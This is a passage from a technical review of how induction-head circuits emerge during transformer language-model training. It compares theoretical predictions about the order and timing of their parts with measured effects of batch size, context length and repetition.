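The second head still passed through the intermediate stage. Around update 30,000, its attention showed the pattern of the label-only solution. The measures of that pattern changed abruptly, but accuracy did not jump with them. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that similar changes may occur in large language models without being visible in their smooth loss curves.

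This is plausible, but the evidence for it consists of progress measures. Attention can rise sharply even when the weights change gradually, because it passes through a softmax. The rise can also result from improvement elsewhere in the network, as Singh and colleagues showed for copying. Clamping one head while the other trains could help separate these explanations.

Having several heads doesn't always smooth the training curve. Singh and colleagues' network had eight heads per layer, and its loss still fell in one sharp drop. Its induction heads all learned the same solution, and none raised accuracy above chance until the circuit began to work. In Minegishi and colleagues' network, the heads learned different solutions that each improved accuracy somewhat, so their separate jumps could blend into a smoother rise.

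## The order of events in language model training

The three-parameter models predict that copying (c) starts to grow first, matching (m) second and previous-token attention (p) last. But in a small language model trained on ordinary text, previous-token heads formed before induction heads. Part of this conflict comes from comparing attention weights with parameters. The rest probably comes from the data, because attending to the previous token helps a model predict text even when it has no induction head.

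### Five stages of training

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with two attention layers, no feed-forward layers and about 3 million parameters. They trained it on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text, using a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens.

Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages using the local learning coefficient, which is lower when there are more ways to change the weights without raising the loss much. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the current loss shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the coefficient. If the loss rises as x² along a single weight, the range of x that keeps the loss within ε is proportional to ε^½, so λ is ½. If it rises as x⁴, the loss is flatter near the minimum and λ is ¼. They put a boundary wherever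 the curve of this coefficient levelled off, then looked for what the model had learned in each stage.

| Updates | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predictions approach the frequencies of token pairs in the training data |
| 900–6,500 | The model starts to use token positions and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Two first-layer heads attend more and more to the previous token |
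| 8,500–17,000 | Two second-layer heads become induction heads, and in-context learning improves |

They found no significant change in the fifth stage.

The induction circuit therefore forms in two steps. The researchers measured these steps with two scores, computed on sequences of random tokens. The previous-token score is a head's average attention from the last token to the one before it. The prefix-matching score measures how strongly a head attends from a repeated token to its earlier occurrence. The previous-token score rose during the third and fourth stages, while the prefix-matching score rose only during the fourth.

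The stage boundaries don't mark when each part of the circuit began to form. In the second stage, some first-layer heads already attended slightly more to the previous token. The heads of the future induction circuit also began to compose then, meaning that the second-layer heads started to read from the residual stream directions that the first-layer heads write to. Hoogland and colleagues measured this composition from the weights alone. They multiplied a first-layer head's writing matrix by a second-layer head's matching matrix and compared the size of the product with the sizes of the two matrices. Singh and colleagues' clamping experiments suggested that this connection between the heads matters more than previous-token attention.

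The third stage is hard to explain with theories based on saddle points. In a deep linear network, each step makes the solution more complex, but in this stage the learning coefficient fell, which suggests that the model became simpler. Hoogland and colleagues say that current theories don't account for this. However, estimates of the learning coefficient are less reliable in the middle of training, because it is defined only at a minimum of the loss.

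Other random seeds gave similar stages, but the researchers present the run as a case study and don't claim that all transformers develop this way.

### Comparing attention weights with the theory

The order of these scores doesn't contradict Reddy's formula. In the formula, previous-token attention also rises before attention to the correct label, even though m is ahead of p.

It is harder to reconcile the formula with how long previous-token attention rises before the induction stage. In the solutions for Reddy's formula and for Muşat and colleagues' network, previous-token attention stays low until roughly the last tenth of the plateau. In Hoogland and colleagues' model, it had been rising for at least 2,000 of the 8,500 updates that preceded the induction stage. The comparison is rough because gradient-flow time doesn't translate exactly into updates.

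The place of copying in the order has not been tested. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied an induction head in Pythia-14M, the smallest of a family of language models released for research on training. They measured the head's output by removing the head and recording how far the correct token's logit fell. During training, this drop grew together with the head's attention score. But removing a head that copies perfectly and attends to the wrong place would barely affect the correct logit, so the head could have been able to copy much earlier. A better test would be to give the head perfect attention in each saved snapshot, as Singh and colleagues did.

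Chen and colleagues also retrained four Pythia models, saving frequent snapshots. For each model, they chose one head of each type and a window of updates that covered its formation.

| Model size (parameters) | Previous-token head | Induction head |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0–1,199 | 1,000–1,999 |
| 31 million | 0–1,099 | 0–1,199 |
| 70 million | 0–899 | 0–999 |
| 160 million | 0–699 | 0–799 |

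The previous-token window ends first in every model, but by only 100 updates in the three larger ones. The researchers chose these windows for a different purpose, so the windows are weak evidence about order.

We have learned little from larger models so far. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined three models with about a billion active parameters. Both kinds of head formed within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training, but the snapshots were too far apart to show which formed first. In Pythia 1B, one snapshot was taken at 1.1 billion tokens and the next at 6.3 billion. Xu also found that the heads that first showed induction behavior overlapped by only about a third with those that showed it at the end, so following a single head can give a misleading date for the whole circuit.

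### Why text trains the previous-token head early

On the item-label task with random labels, p gets almost no gradient until copying and matching have begun. On text, previous-token attention is useful even without them. The tokenizer for Hoogland and colleagues' model has a vocabulary of 5,000 and splits "Python" into four tokens: P, y, th and on. Many tokens can follow "th", but "on" is much more likely if the token before "th" was "y". A first-layer head that attends to "y" can raise the logit of "on" without using the second layer. This adds a term to the gradient on p that doesn't depend on matching or on copying a token from the context, so p can start to grow immediately.

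The timing supports this explanation. The model learned common sequences of three and four tokens in the second stage, just as previous-token attention began to increase. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that previous-token heads may have been involved.

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), Wang, Hoogland and colleagues looked for this earlier role in the same model. They computed the learning coefficient for one head at a time on text generated by a one-layer transformer, so the text contained only patterns that one layer can learn. From the third stage onwards, the heads held relatively less information about these patterns. At 8,500 updates, the heads that would become previous-token heads were still helping to predict simple sequences of a few tokens, but they had taken on other roles by the end of training.

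They therefore lowered the loss before any induction heads existed to use their output. However, Wang and colleagues found that the heads that became induction heads also played this early role, so the role doesn't by itself explain why p would get ahead of m. The sequences can also involve tokens further back than the previous one.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) removed most of the reward for copying in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by training a billion-parameter model while ignoring its loss on any token that completed a pair already seen in the context. This excluded 31.7% of tokens. In ordinary training, 12 of the 128 heads suddenly reached prefix-matching scores above 80%, but in the altered run only one head passed 80%, and its score rose over about 1,800 updates.

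That head could match on earlier tokens only if the model stored each token's predecessor, so the model apparently learned to store some of this information for reasons other than copying. The test doesn't fully rule out copying as a reason, because near-duplicates, such as "National" with and without a leading space, still rewarded it somewhat.

Previous-token information alone doesn't produce an induction head. Şahin and colleagues took the output that a layer with previous-token heads produced at update 5,000 of the ordinary run and inserted it into the same model at its random starting weights. The highest prefix-matching score in the later layers rose only from 0.076 to 0.122, so the model still had to learn matching. However, the heads that responded most were also among the strongest at the end of training, so the starting weights seem to favor certain heads.

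### Supplying the previous token in the keys

The smeared-key experiment by Olsson and colleagues tests whether the missing previous-token step delays the circuit. Each head has one extra trainable number, α, and the key at position j becomes

σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

where σ turns α into a proportion between 0 and 1. If α is 0, half of each key comes from the previous token. The values don't change, so the head still copies the content of the position it attends to. The change therefore supplies what matching needs without passing the previous token directly to the output.

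In-context learning appeared earlier with this change. Olsson and colleagues had reasoned that if induction heads were just one of several major causes of in-context learning, only part of the improvement would move earlier. They consider the experiment medium-strength evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones, which might also use other mechanisms.

The reduced models predict that the loss falls much sooner if labels already attend to their items. In a numerical solution of Muşat and colleagues' formula with 16 pairs, the loss halves after about 25 units of gradient-flow time if every label attends fully to its item from the start, compared with about 625 if this attention, p, has to be learned. Copying still passes one half before matching does in the faster case, at about 10 units compared with 16.

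The experiment doesn't show when previous-token information normally becomes available. If training on text already produces previous-token attention early, supplying only the attention should save little time. Much of the gain in deeper models may then come from also skipping the steps of writing the previous token into the residual stream and learning to read it there.

### No sign of a trigger in the data

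A sudden change could also come from the data, for example if a batch of unusually repetitive text came just before the circuit formed. Chen and colleagues looked for such a trigger using influence functions, which estimate how a chosen measure would change if one training sequence had more weight in training. Their measure was a particular head's contribution to copying.

The 10% of sequences with the highest scores accounted for up to half of the total influence. Many were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX or the same few letters repeated over and over. When the researchers retrained the models without the gradients from the most influential sequences, the heads formed later or more weakly. Repeating those sequences made the heads form sooner, while removing or repeating random sequences had little effect.

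These influential sequences were spread evenly over training, with no cluster before the jump. Chen and colleagues also replaced the influential sequences in updates 1,400 to 1,500 with ones from earlier or later in training, and the replacements worked well wherever they came from. The induction score still rose noticeably when the researchers masked the gradients of a random 95% of the sequences in the emergence window, which would probably have removed a single rare trigger.

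The toy models lead us to expect this. Their equations use the same average data throughout, yet the loss drops suddenly. Repeated text provides a useful gradient from early on, but at first that gradient only changes parts of the circuit that have little effect on the loss. Later, the same kind of text has a much larger effect because the other parts are in place.

The even spread of repetitive sequences is weak evidence against a trigger. The training text is shuffled, and the published procedure scores all the sequences using one set of weights, so the spread would be even whatever caused the jump. The replacement and masking experiments are stronger evidence.

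Chen and colleagues call the process steady accumulation and suggest that the heads form once the model has seen enough tokens. The number of updates explains the result of their masking experiment at least as well. Each update uses 1,024 sequences, so masking 95% of them still leaves about 51 sequences, or roughly 100,000 tokens. Adam rescales its steps, so the smaller sample makes each update noisier but not much smaller. But masking began when the circuit was already partly built, and the score didn't have to reach its usual level to count as a rise. Aoyama and colleagues report that both batch size and context length affect the emergence time.

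The effect of masking depends on which tokens are masked. When Şahin and colleagues masked the tokens that an induction head could predict, the model completed repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy after 5,000 updates. When they masked the same number of tokens at random, accuracy was 93.5%, almost the same as with ordinary training.

### The same text at different times

In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) retrained Pythia-14M because its public snapshots were too far apart to show the transition. They saved the model every 100 updates for the first 20,000 updates and tested it on random sequences whose second half repeated the first. No two sequences shared any tokens.

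The researchers then made many small changes to the weights and recorded which losses rose and fell together. At one point in training, the losses on the repeated halves of different sequences suddenly began to do so. The sequences had no tokens in common, so this points to a general copying mechanism. The heads' attention-based induction scores began to rise just before this, so the new measure did not detect the change any earlier.

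In the public version of the model, Lee and colleagues found that the link between tokens that complete repeated pairs started to shift earlier on ordinary text, at about update 128. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that induction heads appeared in seven Pythia models at around update 1,000. The early shift may be a sign of the circuit building up, but it could also come from learning ordinary token statistics, since common word pieces form repeated pairs too.

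Lee and colleagues also trained a model with 3 million parameters several times from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order. In each run they multiplied the loss on tokens that completed a repeated pair by four for only 500 updates, and they varied when those updates came. Without this increase, the induction heads formed at about update 7,000. Starting the increase at update 4,000 or 5,000 made them form earlier, as early as update 5,000. An increase in the first 1,500 updates delayed the heads or stopped them from forming stably, and one at update 2,000 made little difference to the timing.

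The reduced models explain why the boost works best when the circuit is partly built. They don't explain why it does harm early on, since a stronger gradient on c, m and p should never slow them down. Perhaps the model first learned to predict those tokens in some other way, for example by memorizing common pairs, and this left a smaller gradient for the circuit or changed weights that the circuit needed later. Each window had only one run, so the exact boundaries between harm and help are uncertain.

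### Two meanings of bigram statistics

Hoogland and colleagues' model learned bigram statistics long before it formed an induction circuit. At about 900 updates, its predictions came within 0.3 nats of the best possible match to the frequencies of token pairs in the training data. The stage in which induction heads formed began at 8,500 updates.

This early stage differs from the bigram solution of the Markov chain task. Hoogland and colleagues counted pairs over the whole training set, while Edelman and colleagues' networks counted them within each context. After "Mrs", the training-set counts favor surnames that are common in the training data, while the in-context counts favor "Dursley" if that is the name in the story. A transformer can store the training-set counts in its token vectors and output weights without using attention. A statistical induction head computes the in-context counts.

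Unlike learning the unigram solution on Markov chains, learning a fixed table of token pairs doesn't teach a model to copy from its context. A language model may still learn to favor words that have already occurred in its context before it learns to match, but Hoogland and colleagues didn't measure this. Comparing each snapshot's predictions with the word counts in the context would show whether this stage exists.

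The common three- and four-token sequences that the model learned next are a likelier source of reusable parts, and they train previous-token attention. The easy early solution on the item-label task trains c, while the easy early solutions in text seem to train p. Adding fixed three-token patterns to the item-label task would test this explanation. If it is correct, p should start to grow before m, even though the network and the induction part of the task are unchanged.

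## Predicted and measured times of appearance in language models

Ordinary text changes how long the induction circuit takes to form, as well as the order of its parts. A longer context makes the circuit form much later in the toy models, but after fewer updates in the language models that Aoyama and colleagues trained on web text. They also found that a formula using only batch size and context size predicts fairly well when the circuit forms.

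### A formula for the emergence time

Aoyama and colleagues trained 32 models with the GPT-2 architecture on a billion tokens each. Eighteen have two layers and 50 million parameters, and the rest have 125 million or 350 million parameters. The batch size B is the number of sequences in each update, and the context size C is the number of tokens in each sequence. For the smallest models, they varied C from 4 to 2,048 with B fixed at 16, and B from 4 to 512 with C fixed at 1,024. They also analyzed six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which have a B of 1,024 and a C of 2,048.

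The measured emergence time is based on the highest prefix-matching score of any attention head in each snapshot of a model. Three connected straight lines were fitted to these scores, for the flat start, the steep rise and the final plateau. The emergence time is the point where the first two lines meet, which marks the start of the rise, when the model can't yet complete repeated pairs reliably.

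No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. For the remaining 35 models, the best fit is

updates = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000. Each update processes B × C tokens, so the emergence time in tokens is

tokens = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, the formula gives a predicted time of appearance of about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. In three runs with these settings, the measured time averaged about 3,200 updates.

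| Change | Updates before the circuit forms | Tokens before the circuit forms |
|---|---|---|
| Double the context size | 35% fewer | 30% more |
| Double the batch size | 23% fewer | 55% more |

With Pythia's settings, the formula gives about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens. Training settings alone can therefore change the number of tokens almost twentyfold, which helps explain why earlier measurements varied so much.

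### How far to trust the formula

The correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens overstates how well the formula fits. Both numbers include B × C as a factor, which ranges from about 500 to 2 million, so they would correlate strongly even if the formula for updates were poor. In a fairer test, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 80% of the models and used it to predict the number of updates for the rest. It explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

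Model size had no significant effect, but the uncertainty is wide enough that a model ten times larger could need about a quarter fewer updates or a third more. Size may matter below 50 million parameters. The window that Chen and colleagues chose for the induction head in Pythia-14M runs from 1,000 to 1,999 updates, well after the 390 updates the formula predicts, although they didn't choose it to mark when the rise starts.

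A power law implies the same percentage reduction each time B or C doubles. In the runs that Aoyama and colleagues repeated with three random seeds, the reductions became smaller:

| Change | Measured reduction in updates per doubling | Reduction from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| C from 64 to 256, with B = 16 | 42% | 35% |
| C from 256 to 1,024, with B = 16 | 31% | 35% |
| C from 1,024 to 2,048, with B = 16 | 11% | 35% |
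| B from 16 to 128, with C = 1,024 | 33% | 23% |
| B from 128 to 512, with C = 1,024 | 8% | 23% |

The formula is therefore a rough average over the settings tested, and extending it to much larger batches or contexts is risky.

The learning-rate schedule accounts for a small part of the context effect. The learning rate rose during the first 1% of every run, or 10 million tokens. With 16 sequences of 64 tokens per update, the rise lasted for about 9,800 of the 20,300 updates before the circuit formed. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, it lasted for only about 600 of 3,200. If the rise was linear, correcting for it reduces the difference between these two settings from 6.3-fold to 5.3-fold.

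Xu's measurements of Pythia 1B agree with the formula. At update 512, the head that would become the model's strongest induction head favored the correct token over other tokens by a factor of 3.9. By update 1,000, the best head favored it by a factor of 125. Both figures are consistent with a rise that starts around update 390.

The formula fits OLMo 1B less clearly. OLMo's updates contain about as many tokens as Pythia's, so the formula predicts that the rise starts before one billion tokens. Xu reports the first strong induction head at 2 billion tokens in one analysis and at about 10 billion in another. Xu's criterion is a factor of 50, so a head would meet it some time after its score began to rise, but a delay until 10 billion tokens is hard to explain this way.

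The estimated time of appearance can vary considerably with the measure used. In the small model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that the connection between the heads first strengthened at about update 2,000, long before the prefix-matching scores rose.

### Opposite effects of a longer context

The theorem by Muşat and colleagues and the associative recall experiments by Zucchet and colleagues both give a longer wait when the context contains more pairs:

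| Setting | Unit of time | Emergence time after doubling the context |
|---|---|---|
| Three-parameter network | Gradient-flow time | 4 times as long |
| Transformers on associative recall | Updates | 4.8 times as long |
| Language models on web text | Updates | 0.65 times as long |

When training time is counted in tokens, the two kinds of experiment agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size. Doubling the number of pairs in the recall task also roughly doubles the tokens per update, so the circuit takes about 9.5 times as many tokens to form. On text, it takes 1.3 times as many.

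The different definitions of emergence don't explain the conflict. Zucchet and colleagues waited for 5% accuracy, while Aoyama and colleagues looked for the start of a rise in attention. But when Aoyama and colleagues fitted their formula to accuracy on repeated sequences, doubling the context still reduced the number of updates before emergence by 42%. Accuracy started to rise later than attention, at about 9,200 updates in the example with 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

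A larger difference is which predictions the training loss includes. In the toy tasks, it includes only the one at the end of each sequence, so doubling the number of pairs makes every scored prediction harder. A language model is scored on every token, so the first 1,024 predictions in a 2,048-token sequence are as easy as they would be in a 1,024-token sequence.

In the network of Muşat and colleagues, the early gradient on matching is about 1/(2N²) when N pairs precede the query. If the network instead made a scored prediction after each pair, the average gradient would be about 0.8/N by a rough calculation, because the early predictions would contribute most of it. Doubling the context would then roughly double the wait instead of quadrupling it. This would reduce the conflict between predicted and measured times, but it can't explain why the wait on text gets shorter as the context grows.

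### More tokens, more repeats or harder retrieval

Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context has two helpful effects and one harmful one. It gives each update more tokens and a higher rate of repeated pairs, but it also makes retrieval harder, because the earlier match is further away and competes with more tokens. They think the helpful effects dominate in text, while the recall task isolates the harmful one.

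In a separate experiment, they also found that more repetition made the induction score rise faster but didn't significantly change when the rise began. If that result is right, the part of their explanation about repeated pairs can't account for why the circuit starts to form after fewer updates.

The explanation based on tokens per update is stronger, because larger batches also make the circuit form earlier. The formula has a larger exponent for context (0.62) than for batch size (0.37), but this could be because the runs covered different ranges. Runs that varied context used up to about 33,000 tokens per update, while runs that varied batch size used up to about 524,000. The benefit of more tokens levels off, so the batch exponent would be smaller even if context had no effect beyond adding tokens.

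A better comparison starts from the same setting, 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Doubling the sequence length reduced the number of updates by 11%, while adding more sequences reduced it by an average of 33% per doubling. At this length, extra tokens therefore helped less when they made the context longer than when they added sequences, as the retrieval explanation predicts. The 11% figure is uncertain because it corresponds to about 11 million tokens, and the snapshots were 10 million tokens apart.

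Aoyama and colleagues present more direct evidence in an appendix. They varied the context length from 64 to 4,096 tokens, with 128 sequences per batch, and the circuit formed later at the longest contexts. They call harder retrieval "only a plausible account" of this reversal, and they don't know whether it would occur in other settings. They are right to be cautious because the experiment changed all three factors at once.

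A cleaner test would train on sequences of 2,048 tokens but limit attention to the previous 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens, which keeps the number of tokens per update fixed. It would also exclude from the loss any repeated pair that only the longer windows can reach, so that the useful repeats are the same for every window length. If harder retrieval delays the circuit, it should then form later with longer windows.

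### Why batch size matters

Gradient flow leaves out batch noise, so the toy models predict that, at a fixed learning rate, the induction circuit forms after the same number of updates for every batch size. If the amount of data determined when the circuit forms, it would instead form after a fixed number of tokens.

Neither prediction holds. At a context of 1,024 tokens, the circuit formed after about 3,200 updates (53 million tokens) with 16 sequences per batch, and after 810 updates (about 430 million tokens) with 512. A lack of data can't explain the delay with the larger batch, since an eighth as many tokens were enough with the smaller one.

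Most of the reduction in updates came before the batch reached 128 sequences. This suggests that noise from small batches delays the circuit's formation and that gradient flow becomes a better approximation as the noise shrinks. Aoyama and colleagues similarly relate this to the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches improve the gradient estimate very little.

The way Adam scales its steps could account for how strongly batch size affects the number of updates needed. Adam divides each step by the typical gradient size, which falls as 1/√B with batch size B when noise dominates. The useful part of each step then grows as √B, so the number of updates should fall as B^−0.5. Once the true gradient dominates, larger batches should make no difference. The measured number of updates fell roughly as B^−0.58 between 16 and 128 sequences per batch, and roughly as B^−0.13 between 128 and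 512. This comparison assumes that Aoyama and colleagues used Adam or a close variant, as is usual for language models.

Forming the circuit after fewer updates doesn't always lead to a better model. With 1,024-token contexts and a fixed budget of a billion tokens, a batch size of 64 gave the lowest final validation loss, although larger batches formed the circuit after fewer updates. Larger batches also mean fewer updates in total, which probably cancels the benefit.

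### Repetition and the start of the rise

Repetition shortens the plateau in the toy models and in associative recall. To test the effect on text, Aoyama and colleagues divided web text into chunks of 64 tokens and varied the share of chunks with at least one repeated token pair from 30% to 100%. They kept the batch size and context size the same.

With 30% repetition, no induction head formed. In the other seven runs, more repetition made the score rise more steeply, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The circuit also tended to form earlier with more repetition, but this correlation (−0.64) was not statistically significant.

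This is weak evidence against the toy models, because with seven runs a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. But the predicted effect is fairly large. In a gradient-flow model, chunks without a repeated pair contribute nothing to matching, so cutting the share that have one from 100% to 40% should make the circuit take about two and a half times as long to appear. Training several seeds at each level would show whether a change of that size occurs.

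The experiment also varied how many chunks contained any repetition, whereas the theory is mainly about how often one particular pair recurs within a context.

Other interventions have had clearer effects. Chen and colleagues added synthetic repetitive sequences to the training of four Pythia models while their induction heads were forming, and the heads developed faster in all four. Sequences based on what influenced the 14-million-parameter model worked better on the 160-million-parameter model than sequences based on what influenced the larger model. But they compared scores at the end of a training interval, and a higher final score could come from an earlier start or a steeper rise.

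Lee and colleagues temporarily increased the loss on repeated pairs, which gives better evidence about timing because it could make induction heads form earlier. But it did so only when the circuit was already partly built, so it doesn't show that repetition throughout training shortens the initial delay.

*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) describes a design that replaces a small part of the natural training text with synthetic copying examples and keeps total compute the same. Fitting separate lines to the flat start and the rise in such runs would show which one the extra copying changes.

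### When no induction head forms

Aoyama and colleagues also asked how much repetition a model needs to form an induction head at all. They used two measures:

- **Frequency** is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context.
- **Reliability** is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before.

In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Of those four, only A and E are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

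The researchers trained 60 models on artificial sequences of 64 tokens. The sequences followed the token-pair statistics of web text, but the second half of each one had a set frequency and reliability. The fitted boundary between success and failure is

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

For the fitted prefix-matching score to reach one half, reliability has to be about 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01, 0.37 at 0.1, and 0.20 at 0.5. Somewhat weaker heads can form when reliability is just below these values. Reliability matters more than frequency, because a head that copies the token that followed last time is useful only if the same token tends to follow again.

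The boundary doesn't transfer directly to natural text. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, 64-token sequences have an average frequency of 0.17 and a reliability of 0.07. At that frequency, the boundary requires a reliability of about 0.30, and the fitted formula gives a score close to zero. But models trained on ordinary web text with 64-token contexts did form induction heads.

The averages probably hide the most useful repetitions. In a story, the same surname may follow "Mrs" nearly every time, while "the" is followed by a different word at almost every use. Aoyama and colleagues gave all tokens the same repetition rate and note that this may not hold in natural language. In real text, a few tokens that are very reliably followed by the same token could be enough to train the circuit.

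Other features of the data mattered near the boundary. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, an induction head formed in only one of nine kinds of synthetic data. In that data, each token affected the next, tokens belonged to categories whose members had similar successors, and a few tokens were much more common than the rest.

When each token was drawn independently of the one before, apart from the imposed repeats, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even with a frequency and reliability of 0.9. Other measures showed that these models could still copy, so they may have used another mechanism. The toy models don't predict this difference, since their circuits form on completely random item-label pairs.

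It's also unclear whether the boundary is permanent. In the gradient-flow models, a weak gradient delays the circuit but doesn't prevent it from forming. Each of these runs ended after a billion tokens, so some models below the boundary might have formed induction heads later. At very low reliability, though, an induction head may not improve predictions, because a fixed table of common token pairs already predicts some of the repeats.

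### Which predictions hold

The table covers the predictions that researchers have compared with results from training on text. Its conclusions about context apply to contexts of up to 2,048 tokens.

| Account | Prediction | Measurement on text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting parts | The circuit forms abruptly after a delay | Induction scores stay flat, then rise sharply | Holds, but many models predict it |
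| Three-parameter network | The width of the network doesn't affect the wait | No significant effect of size from 50 million to 7 billion parameters | Holds within the uncertainty |
| Three-parameter network | Doubling the number of pairs makes the wait 4 times as long | Doubling the context means 35% fewer updates | Fails if context size stands for the number of pairs |
| Associative recall law | Doubling the number of pairs means 4.8 times as many updates | Doubling the context means 35% fewer updates | Fails in the same way |
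| Gradient flow | Batch size doesn't affect the number of updates | A quarter as many updates with 512 sequences as with 16 | Fails for small batches, nearly holds above 128 |
| Data threshold | The circuit forms after a fixed number of tokens | Eight times as many tokens with 512 sequences as with 16 | Fails as the only cause of the delay |
| Models with repetition | More repetition means an earlier start | Steeper rise, no significant change in the start | Unsettled |
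| Nested softmaxes | Copying starts first, then matching, then previous-token attention | Previous-token attention rises well before induction | Order of the last two doubtful, copying untested |

The N² law fails to predict the effect of context size on text when its number of pairs is replaced directly with the number of tokens. It could still describe how much harder retrieval delays induction circuits, because nobody has tested it on text while keeping the tokens per update and the number of useful repeats fixed.

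The product model also predicts that the wait depends on the size of the starting weights, one of several predictions still untested. Aoyama and colleagues varied only the random seed, which typically changed the emergence time by 2% to 16%. Training the same language model with several sizes of starting weights would test the product model's prediction directly.

The recall experiments also predict that induction circuits form later when the vocabulary is larger. All the GPT-2 models that Aoyama and colleagues trained on natural text had the same vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so they do not test this prediction. They compared other tokenizers only by counting repeated tokens. A smaller vocabulary splits words into more pieces and so creates more repeated tokens, so an experiment would have to separate the effect of repetition from that of vocabulary size itself.

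The choice of optimizer may also matter. In Zucchet and colleagues' single-search task, a longer context lengthened the plateau more with plain gradient descent than with Adam. If the same holds for text, longer contexts should speed up the formation of induction heads less with plain gradient descent than with Adam, or even delay it. Large batches would be best for testing this, because gradient noise would interfere least with the comparison.
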